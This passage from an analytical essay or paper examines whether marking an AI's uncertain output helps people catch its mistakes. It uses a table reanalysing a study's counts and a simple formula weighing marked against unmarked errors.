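Marking uncertainty seems safer than marking importance, because the colour prompts people to check instead of giving them a reason to agree. But people may then assume that anything unmarked is correct, just as some apparently assumed that toxic comments with no red words and mammograms with no box were fine.

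The study with similar examples provides a rough test of this danger. The display was in effect a warning about the AI's answer to the current case when the AI had been wrong about both examples, and reassuring when it had been right about both. The table, calculated from the reported counts for both tasks, covers the 78 cases in which the AI was wrong about the current person and participants saw examples.

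| AI's predictions for the two examples | Cases | Correct answers alone | Correct answers with AI and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 |

A clear warning helped people reject the AI's mistake and, in some cases, correct their own. Without one, they did worse than they had alone. The examples may not have caused all of that loss, since a wrong recommendation would probably have misled some people even with no explanation. Still, the display did not protect people from the more than two-thirds of the AI's mistakes that came without a clear warning.

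Warnings also made people less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was correct. Among people who were first wrong when the AI was right, 21 of 27 changed to the correct answer if the AI had been right about both examples, but only 5 of 15 did if it had been wrong about one.

Whether uncertainty marks help overall depends on how many mistakes they cover and how much less carefully people read everything else. Let s be the share of mistakes that the marks cover, m the share of marked mistakes that a person catches, and u the share of unmarked mistakes that the person catches. Then

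*Share of mistakes caught = s × m + (1 − s) × u*

Suppose a person catches 40 percent of mistakes when nothing is marked. With marks, she catches 90 percent of the marked mistakes but only 20 percent of the others, because she trusts the unmarked text more than before. If the marks cover 70 percent of mistakes, she catches 69 percent in total, a large improvement. If they cover only 30 percent, she catches 41 percent, almost no improvement. If she also stops checking the unmarked text, she catches 27 percent, fewer than she would catch without marks.

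A developer could mark a larger share of the mistakes by colouring more of the text, but this would also colour more correct words. People would waste time checking these and might learn to ignore the marks, as crowdworkers apparently did with useless highlights on book reviews. The choice of signal therefore matters more than the choice of colour. A good signal covers many mistakes with few marks, whereas marks based on generation probability can fall on harmless differences in wording.

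The search and code experiments suggest that uncertainty marks can help when the signal is good. They do not show that the marks are safer than importance highlights in general, because neither experiment compared the two on the same answers. Such a comparison should count the marked and unmarked mistakes that people accept separately. Otherwise, a large drop in accepted marked mistakes could hide a rise in unmarked ones.
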